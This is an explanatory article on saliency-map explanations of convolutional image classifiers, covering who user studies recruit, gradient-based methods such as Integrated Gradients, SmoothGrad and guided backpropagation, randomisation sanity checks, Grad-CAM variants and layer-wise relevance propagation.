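# User studies of saliency-map explanations of convolutional networks with lay and expert participants

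## What a saliency map shows and who is asked to judge it

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel or region of a photograph affected the output of an image-classifying neural network, according to the method that computed the map. It usually appears as colours laid over the photograph, and researchers also call it a heatmap or an attribution map. Developers use these maps because the networks are hard to inspect directly. A network can contain millions of numerical weights, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own.

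User studies show people these maps and record how they use them or what they think of them. In the review *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, the psychologist Romy Müller (2024) found 68 studies that measured how well people performed a task. They appeared in 52 publications, the earliest from 2016 and most from after 2020.

### From pixels to a label

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses a photograph of a dog with a copy of Molnar's book. The network is VGG-16, a convolutional neural network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. It labeled the photograph "greyhound" with a probability of 35%.

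The network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150,000 numbers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across this grid. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the photograph resembles the pattern in the filter.

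One layer applies many filters and so produces many feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to those. Early layers respond to simple things such as colours and edges, and deeper layers to larger patterns (*Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping*, 2025). In the dog photograph, an early filter might respond to the line of the dog's back and also to the edge of the book, while a later one might respond to a narrow muzzle. Nobody chooses these patterns, because the filters' weights are learned in training. Between convolutional layers, pooling layers shrink the feature maps by replacing each small block of values with its average or maximum. The last feature maps are therefore much coarser than the photograph, but each cell still corresponds to a region of it.

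The final layers combine these feature maps into one number per class, the class score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

A class's probability can change while its score stays the same, which matters for anyone who wants to explain that class alone. Suppose an invented network gives an image scores of 4 for greyhound, 3 for whippet and 1 for book. Softmax turns the greyhound score into a probability of 71%. If the whippet score drops to 1, the greyhound probability rises to 91%, although the greyhound score is still 4. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which introduced one of the first methods for computing saliency maps,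 therefore used class scores instead of probabilities.

Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole network as one differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how fast the output changes when any input changes slightly. The gradient of the greyhound score is the list of these rates, one for each of the 150,000 input numbers. If the rate for a pixel value is 0.02, raising that value by one unit raises the score by about 0.02. If the rate is negative, raising the value lowers the score.

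Simonyan and colleagues motivate the idea with a much simpler model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

In that model the weights $w_c$ are the gradient, and a large weight marks an important pixel in every image. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near any one photograph, a weighted sum of the pixels approximates the network's score. The gradient at that photograph gives the weights, which hold only for small changes to it.

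Gradient-based methods build a saliency map from the rates at which the class score changes with the pixel values or with the activations at an internal layer. Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the photograph and record how the score changes.

### Where, but not what

A saliency map is meant to show which regions of an image affected a score, such as the greyhound score, more than others. Methods can disagree about which regions those are. Molnar computed maps of the dog photograph with three gradient-based methods, using the same network and label each time. Two of them highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. The third, Grad-CAM, highlighted only the area of the book, which in Molnar's view "makes no sense at all". Molnar also concedes that no ground truth exists for such maps, since nobody has an independent record of what the network relied on. The area of the book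 may really have raised the greyhound score.

Even if the map marked the dog's head, a viewer would not know which property of the head mattered. It could be the shape of the muzzle, the texture of the coat or a patch of brightness. The overview *xAI-CV* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the pattern behind a marked region of a bird could be "bird beak" or just "bright area". People guess which pattern it is, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that their guess can differ from what the network uses.

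A saliency map can look sensible even when the network's label is wrong. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) includes two maps for the label "train". The first photograph shows a train, and the map marks the rails beneath it. The second has no train, but the network applied the label anyway, and the map marks edges that look like rails. Someone who accepts rails as good evidence for a train would find both maps reasonable, and would have to look at the second photograph to discover the error.

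Viewers may also bring different questions to the same map. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have never agreed on what the maps are for. Most methods address only questions like "Why husky?" and not "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" A highlighted patch of fur may help to separate a husky from a shih-tzu but have no bearing on why the network chose a dog over a cat. A viewer who does not know which comparison the map concerns can easily misread it.

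### Faithfulness and agreement with human expectation

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network relied on. Agreement with human expectation is a separate property, which researchers often call plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the network was correct.

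A saliency map can be faithful to a network and still look absurd to a person. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained two small networks to tell cats from cars. For the second network, every training photograph of a car had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in its top-left corner. That network got 98% of test photographs right when the cars had the square and 63% when they did not, so it had learned to use the square. On photographs with the square, the brightest point of a pixel-gradient map fell inside it 96% of the time, and that of a Grad-CAM map 100% of the time. For the first network, which had never trained on the square, neither map ever peaked there. Nobody asked to point out the evidence for a car would choose that corner, but the maps correctly showed what the second network was using. The demonstration comes from lecture notes written largely by an AI model,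 and it involves a toy network with one planted cue. Without a planted cue, nobody knows in advance where a faithful map should peak.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that separated photographs of huskies from those of wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and ignored the animal. A faithful saliency map of that network highlights the background. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes evaluations that count how many highlighted pixels fall inside an outline a person has drawn around the object, and these would give the map a low score. Such scoring favours maps of networks that behave as people expect over maps that would expose a fault.

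The opposite mismatch is harder to notice. A map that covers the dog will please most viewers even if the network was responding to the book. Colin and colleagues point out that a person agreeing with the highlighted evidence does not show that the network used it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reports the same concern about explanations in general, that human ratings capture how persuasive an explanation is and participants have little means of judging anything else about it.

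A saliency map can still be both faithful to the network and consistent with what people expect. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) recorded where people attended in images and treated those records as saliency maps of a network. In one comparison, these human attention maps were less faithful than maps from existing methods. In another, involving two models whose workings the participants knew nothing about, they were more faithful in most cases. Whether a map matches human expectation is therefore weak evidence about its faithfulness either way, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether the network uses the same features as people do.

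Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of showing someone every parameter of the network, which would be completely faithful but impossible to understand. Any saliency map that a person can take in at a glance leaves out most of that information.

### Lay users, AI experts and domain experts

A lay user has no special knowledge of machine learning or of the kind of image shown. Such a user might want a map to give them a reason to accept or reject a label. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users reviewed 15 classifications of skin lesions with explanations, and for each one they stated their trust in the prediction and estimated its quality. People without medical training can hardly check such a diagnosis, so they depend on the explanation far more than they would to check the label on a photograph of a dog.

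AI experts have training in machine learning or computer vision, and their most obvious use for a saliency map is to find faults. A developer who sees a map for the label "greyhound" highlight a book has reason to recheck the training photographs. Studies do not always ask AI experts to look for faults. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision and asked them to rate whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings record the students' opinions and do not measure whether maps help them debug a network.

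Domain experts understand what the images show. A radiologist might use a map to check a diagnosis by comparing the marked region with their own reading of the scan. This expertise is specific to the type of image. The same radiologist is not an expert on bird species and may know as little about feature maps as any lay user.

The research has concentrated heavily on lay users. Converted from percentages into numbers of studies, Müller's figures for the 68 studies are as follows.

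| Participants | Studies |
|---|---|
| Lay users, mostly recruited through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk | 42 |
| Not described, presumably lay users | 11 |
| People with a technical background, such as computer science students | 5 |
| Domain experts | 6 |
| AI experts | 4 |

About 69% of the studies used everyday pictures that anyone can classify, and only six used medical images.

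### Tasks about the network and tasks about the image

Müller also sorts the studies by what participants had to decide. In AI-focused tasks, participants judge the network by predicting which label it will give or whether it will be right, or by reporting that it relies on some artefact in the data. In image-focused tasks, they use the network's output to help them judge the picture, for example to name a bird species or say whether a scan contains a tumour. Of the 68 studies, 37 used AI-focused tasks, 27 used image-focused tasks and 4 used both.

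The correct answer for the same picture can differ between the two kinds of task. Molnar's chapter includes a photograph of an octopus that VGG-16 labelled "eel" with a probability of 70%. A participant asked to name the animal should answer "octopus", but one asked to predict the network's label should answer "eel" despite seeing an octopus.

People find it difficult to predict a network's answers, and saliency maps seem to change how they do it. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) analyzed 631 participants and found that those who saw maps were better at anticipating the network's errors but worse at anticipating its correct answers. The paper attributes this to people relying less on their own view of the image when they see a map. That helps with the octopus, which the network gets wrong, but hurts with an ordinary photograph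 that it gets right.

Some researchers distrust AI-focused tasks and call them proxy tasks, because results on them can differ from results on the decisions people need to make. Müller keeps them in the review because developers and safety evaluators need to know what a network is doing. That seems right, as long as nobody treats success at predicting a network's behavior as evidence of better diagnoses.

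### The claim that maps are easy for everyone

According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, early work on saliency maps promised that both novices and experts would find the maps easy to interpret, and that the maps would help people detect unexpected behaviour and develop appropriate trust. They added that they knew of no user study of saliency maps for convolutional networks or models of similar complexity, but Müller's review lists several earlier ones, including one in the 2017 paper that introduced Grad-CAM. The evidence was still thin, however. In the original husky and wolf study, participants saw ten of the classifier's predictions, first without explanations and then with them, and their trust in the classifier fell as the researchers had intended. The classifier had two classes and one glaring flaw, and Alqaraawi and colleagues doubted that the result would carry over to a network with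 many classes and no single obvious bias.

Almost anyone can see at once which part of a photograph is red, but drawing a correct conclusion about the network from that part is harder, as the example of the dog and its book shows. The same viewer can find a map easy to read and still be sure of a wrong conclusion. *xAI-CV* lists "highly intuitive" among the advantages of saliency maps and, among their limitations, the risk that users read too much into the highlighted regions.

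Automated scores could not replace user studies. Müller found that these scores typically diverge from the results of user studies, whether they measure a map's faithfulness to the network or its overlap with the regions that people select.

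## Maps computed from gradients at the pixels

Five common methods use the gradient of a class score to compute a saliency map with a value for every pixel. Each takes a trained network, a photograph and a class, such as greyhound. All five date from 2013 to 2017, and participants in user studies still see such maps.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues first run the photograph through the network to get the class score. They then work backwards from the score, layer by layer, calculating how fast it changes with the values in each layer until they reach the pixels. This backward pass is known as backpropagation, and its result is the gradient:

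$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $I_0$ is the photograph and $S_c$ is again the class score. Each pixel has three rates of change, one per colour, and the map shows the largest of them, ignoring plus and minus signs:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column, and $k$ gives its colour channel. A pixel is bright in the map if a small change in its colour would change the score a lot. The method is fast because it needs only one backward pass.

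Dropping the gradients' signs loses information, but the signs are hard to interpret in photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises balls. A dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient, because darkening it further raises the score, and a white ball on a dark background would have a positive one, although both are equally good evidence for a ball.

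The map is usually a scatter of dots that loosely follows the object. In his chapter *Saliency Maps*, Molnar compares the plain-gradient maps of a soup bowl and an octopus to the afterimage left by looking at the sun. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, which would make everything else look black on an ordinary colour scale, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. The image a participant sees therefore depends on display choices as well as on the network.

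The plain gradient also fails when the network already has more than enough evidence, because of ReLU, a function that most convolutional networks apply after each layer. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. On the backward pass, the gradient stays unchanged where ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero where it was negative.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has a single input:

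$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the ReLU receives $1 - 2 = -1$ and returns 0, so $f(2) = 1$. Changing $x$ to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is 0, even though $x$ is the only input and the output would be 0 without it. In the same way, a greyhound's muzzle could stay dark in the map because it had already saturated part of the network.

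### Gradient times input

One simple variation multiplies each gradient by the pixel value itself:

$$E_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In the weighted-sum model that motivated the plain gradient, pixel $i$ adds its value times its weight to the score, but the plain gradient gives only the weight.

Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the pixel values look simpler and sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. Pixels with a value of zero never appear in the map, so if black is zero, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball, even when the network has correctly recognised it.

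The multiplication also doesn't solve the problem of the flat function, because at $x = 2$ the result for $f$ is $2 \times 0 = 0$.

### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues solved that problem by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline, which is a second image that stands for the absence of any content. The usual baseline is a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, so that with a black baseline the intermediate images are darker versions of the photograph. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between photograph and baseline:

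$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph.

For $f$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output, $f(2) - f(0)$. For every network, the Integrated Gradients values of all pixels add up to the difference between the score of the photograph and the score of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

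In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral and usually comes within 5% of the exact result. Because of completeness, a developer can check the approximation by adding up the map, then use more steps if the total is wrong.

The choice of baseline can change the attribution. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to the same input of 2, because $f$ is already 1 at the baseline and does not change after that. Both attributions are correct, but they measure the change in $f$ from different baselines.

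Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal of its own. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could subtly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and a map computed from that baseline might contain traces of the microscope. A black image or an image of random noise avoids this, and they note that black may give cleaner edges. But a black baseline also brings back the missing black ball, because $x_i - x'_i$, and therefore the map, is zero wherever the photograph has the same value as the baseline. A white baseline would hide white objects for the same reason.

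Integrated Gradients has a more formal justification than the other pixel-gradient methods. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight path always gives equal values to inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several other sets of axioms lead to the same formula. This strengthens the case for the method, although each set fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

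Attribution methods can divide credit for the same output differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1 because it limits the output. A method that averages over the orders of adding the inputs gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

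The maps still show grain and the edges of the photograph, but in Sundararajan and colleagues' examples they highlight distinctive features better than gradient times input does. For a photograph of a diseased retina, the map was positive around the rims of the lesions and negative inside them, which suggested that the network was responding to their boundaries.

### SmoothGrad and the amount of noise

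Gradient maps may be grainy because the scattered pixels matter to the network, or because the gradient is a poor guide to what matters. Smilkov and colleagues found support for the second explanation. When they changed a photograph too slightly for a person to see, the network's label stayed the same, but the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply. Training rewards correct labels and does not require the gradients to be smooth.

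SmoothGrad averages out these swings. It makes $n$ copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The setting $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, or roughly 25 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 255. With no noise, the result is the plain gradient. More noise makes the map smoother, but the gradients are then averaged over copies that look less like the original image. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

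SmoothGrad's developers chose its settings by eye because they had no correct maps to compare against. The best amount of noise also varied from image to image. For Molnar's octopus photograph, the plain-gradient map was unreadable, but the SmoothGrad map mostly covered the animal.

The noise SmoothGrad adds can push a pixel from 250 to 290, a value no photograph contains, and the network's gradients for these altered images go into the average. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found this problem in almost every SmoothGrad map and reported a proportion of added noise as high as 12.6%.

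SmoothGrad does not solve the flat-function problem either. For $f$ at $x = 2$ with a noise level of 0.2, a noisy copy has a nonzero gradient only if it falls below 1. That is five standard deviations away, so the average gradient is practically 0.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if the signal arriving from the layer above is negative:

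$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[a^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

In this formula, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal passed back from the layer above, $a^l$ is the input to the ReLU, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The aim is to show only what raises the output. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient.

The effect is easy to see in a network with two ReLUs that partly cancel:

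$$g(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$$

The function $f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x$ for positive $x$, so its gradient at $x = 1$ is $3 - 2 = 1$. Guided backpropagation receives a signal of 3 at one ReLU and $-2$ at the other, drops the negative signal, and returns 3. If the second weight were $-3$, the input would have no effect on the output, which would always be 0, but guided backpropagation would still return 3 at $x = 1$.

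Guided backpropagation's maps are the most attractive of the five, with crisp outlines on a clean background. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that much of the map is empty because many pixels have no path to the output on which every ReLU is active and every rate of change is positive. Smilkov and colleagues also found these maps the sharpest, but they failed on photographs with uniform backgrounds. When a photograph contained two objects, such as a dog and a cat, guided backpropagation was the worst at separating them by class.

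The table gives each method's result for the two small functions. For both functions, the output rises by 1 as the input goes from 0 to the value shown.

| Method | Typical picture | $f$ at $x = 2$ | $g$ at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Scattered dots | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | Dots and edges from the photograph | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | Finer detail, with edges from the photograph | 1 | 1 |
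| SmoothGrad, noise 0.2 | Softer, more connected patches | about 0 | about 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | Crisp outlines | 0 | 3 |

### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They computed maps for photographs, replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the maps again. They continued towards the input in 17 stages until no trained weights were left, comparing each new map with the original.

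The plain gradient map changed substantially, as did the map from Grad-CAM, which works on a late layer. The guided backpropagation map barely changed, and it still showed the bird when the network's weights were random.

With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar to the original. But when Adebayo and colleagues took plus and minus signs into account, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A person looking at the picture could easily have missed this change.

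A second experiment kept the network's design but shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training set but accuracy no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit for a network trained this way on handwritten digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sudden changes in brightness. The detector uses no trained network, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The researchers traced part of the resemblance to convolution itself. In a uniform patch of an image, neighbouring positions activate the same ReLUs, so their gradients are the same. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random.

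Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found an additional cause for methods that multiply by the input. The multiplication carries the structure of the input into the map, so the maps look alike whatever the weights are.

A sharp map can therefore mislead. A viewer who recognises the outline of a junco in the map may conclude that the network also recognised the bird by its shape, even though a network that had learned nothing could have produced the same outline.

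### Objections to the test

Later papers accepted that a saliency map must depend on the network but disputed what the randomization test proves. One objection is that Integrated Gradients passes if one compares the signed maps. Other researchers had shown this, according to Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, and it fits Adebayo and colleagues' own figures. The result helps a developer who works with the signed values, but not a participant whose map shows only absolute values.

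In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed the similarity between maps from trained and random networks to the photographs used in the test. Most ImageNet pictures contain one object in the centre, so both networks may respond mainly to that object, and similar maps would then be correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore joined pairs of images, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. It passed the sanity check on these tasks, as did the plain gradient.

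Binder and colleagues objected that the test favors noisy maps, because it gives better scores to maps that change more. They proved that a map of random dots, unrelated to the photograph or the network, would get a nearly ideal score on the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. The plain gradient may therefore have scored well partly because its maps are grainy.

They also argued that randomising the top layers does not erase everything the network has learned. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make it affect the output, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In a separate comparison, they covered parts of images with blurred patches and recorded how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation predicted these changes better than the plain gradient, gradient times input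 or Integrated Gradients.

These objections make the test a poor way to rank methods, but they give much less reason to trust a sharp outline as evidence about the network. Yona and Greenfeld needed specially built images to get a clear difference between guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a random one, whereas user studies mostly show ordinary photographs with one main object. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image classifier and took the low similarity between maps as a sign that they reflected what the model had learned. Given Binder and colleagues' result, low similarity is at best a minimum requirement.

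### Different maps from equally good networks

Training begins with random weights, so training the same design twice on the same images produces two different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a network called ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes. All of them got between 87.4% and 89.1% of the validation images right. The researchers then computed maps of the same photographs with every copy and compared what the maps had in common with how much they varied:

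$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average map and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation at each pixel. A ratio below 1 means the differences between networks outweigh what they share.

The ratio was 0.59 for the plain gradient and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients gave 0.68, so smoother maps were not much more consistent. Only Grad-CAM at the last layers scored well above 1, at 2.36. The researchers picked two networks because their maps differed so much, and for one photograph of a golf ball these maps had almost no overlap.

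The random starting weights caused only part of the inconsistency. When every copy started from the same weights and only the random choices during training differed, the ratio improved from 0.69 to 0.83 but remained below 1. Maps were generally less consistent for deeper networks and more consistent for wider ones. Averaging the maps of 30 networks raised the ratio about 5.5-fold but required training all 30.

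Woerl and colleagues stress that this variation does not make any single map wrong. Two networks may reach the same label using different features, and faithful maps should then differ. It is a mistake, though, to treat one network's map as a finding about greyhounds or tumours in general. Similarly, if all the maps in a user study come from one trained network, the participants' results may partly reflect that network and could change if it were retrained.

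### How training changes the clarity of a map

Training also affects how a network's gradient maps look. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, the 2026 paper whose student participants rated maps, examines a stronger intervention called adversarial training. During training, an algorithm alters each image slightly in the way that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. The paper motivates this with a simplified model of one layer, $H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function. If $\phi(x)$ is the plain gradient, then for a photograph $x$ and a slightly changed version $x'$:

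$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The second derivative $H''$ measures how sharply the function bends. Less bending and smaller weights put a tighter limit on how much the map can change.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training made the plain-gradient maps much more concentrated. The Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels account for most of a map's total value, rose from 0.49 to 0.68. The maps also became more robust to noise added to the photographs. But they became less stable by a measure that compares changes in the map with changes in the network's scores. Some maps changed noticeably even though the scores hardly changed.

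To reduce the loss of stability, the researchers added a filter that blurs the feature maps inside the network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the filter restored more than half of the lost stability. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference for the plain gradient. The instability measure fell only from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 after normal training. The students nevertheless rated the maps from the filtered networks highest.

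The clearer maps came from less accurate networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 90.9% to 80.5% with adversarial training. On the ten ImageNet classes, it fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, and to 66.6% with the filter. A developer who retrains a network to get a more readable map therefore gets an explanation of the retrained network and learns little about why the original made its decisions.

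## Maps computed from late layers, relevance rules and altered images

Pixel-level gradient maps are detailed but often grainy, and some hardly change with the class. Other methods avoid raw pixel gradients. Grad-CAM traces gradients back only to a late layer of the network, layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the pixels by its own rule, and perturbation methods hide parts of the photograph and run the network again.

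### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects and still record where those things are. The final layers lose this location information. In VGG-16 these feature maps are 14 by 14 grids.

For each feature map $A^k$, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ cells:

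$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This average becomes the feature map's weight. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and applies ReLU:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Suppose a layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with weights 0.5 and −1:

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} - 1\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

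The top-left cell counts as evidence for the class and the bottom-right cell counts against it, perhaps because that part of the image shows a cat and the class is a dog. ReLU removes the bottom-right cell. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class.

The small grid must then grow to the size of the photograph. Bilinear interpolation gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Enlarging the example to 3 by 3 gives

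$$\begin{bmatrix}2&1&0\\1&0.5&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

When a late-layer map has a single nonzero cell, interpolation creates the fade around it. Each cell of a 14 by 14 map covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, so interpolation turns a few active cells into a smooth blob whose soft edge does not show where the network's evidence ends.

Grad-CAM separates classes well. For a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat, it marked only the cat for the class "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer", whereas guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for both classes. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps to make Guided Grad-CAM, which shows details such as the cat's stripes within the region that Grad-CAM marks. But these details come from guided backpropagation, which can produce similar outlines for a network with random weights.

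Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that averaging the gradients can also put the blob in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map is [[3,3],[0,0]] and its gradients are [[2,0],[0,0]], so only the top-left cell affects the score. The average gradient is 0.5, and Grad-CAM returns [[1.5,1.5],[0,0]], which marks the top-right cell as strongly as the top-left one. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and returns [[6,0],[0,0]]. In their experiments, Grad-CAM often highlighted larger and smoother regions than the network had used.

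### Grad-CAM++

The averaging also makes small objects fainter on the map. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, describe a layer with three feature maps of 80 cells each, which respond to parts of an object that fill 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively. The gradient is 1 in every active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the largest part appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest, even though each active cell affects the score equally. If a photograph contains several dogs, the smaller ones can fade from the map for the same reason.

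Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\;\text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad Y_c = e^{S_c}$$

The coefficients $\alpha^k_{ij}$ come from second and third derivatives, but the method still needs only one backward pass. In the simplified example, each coefficient is one divided by the number of active cells, so all three weights become 1 and all three parts appear equally bright. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show maps that cover several dogs or the whole body of a snake, and they report higher trust among the people who compared the two methods.

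Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients, so its weights are never negative. In Grad-CAM, a feature map that counts against the class can cancel one that counts for it in the same cell. Grad-CAM++ leaves out this contrary evidence, which may explain part of its larger coverage.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) call these shares relevance in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They require the total to stay the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all pixels add up to the output.

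A simple rule gives each lower neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of the upper neuron, $a_i$ is the activation of the lower neuron and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between them. Suppose the upper neuron has a relevance of 8, and three lower neurons contributed 3, 2 and −1 to it. The contributions add up to 4, so the lower neurons receive 6, 4 and −2. The negative share goes to the neuron whose contribution lowered the sum. Each lower neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons above it.

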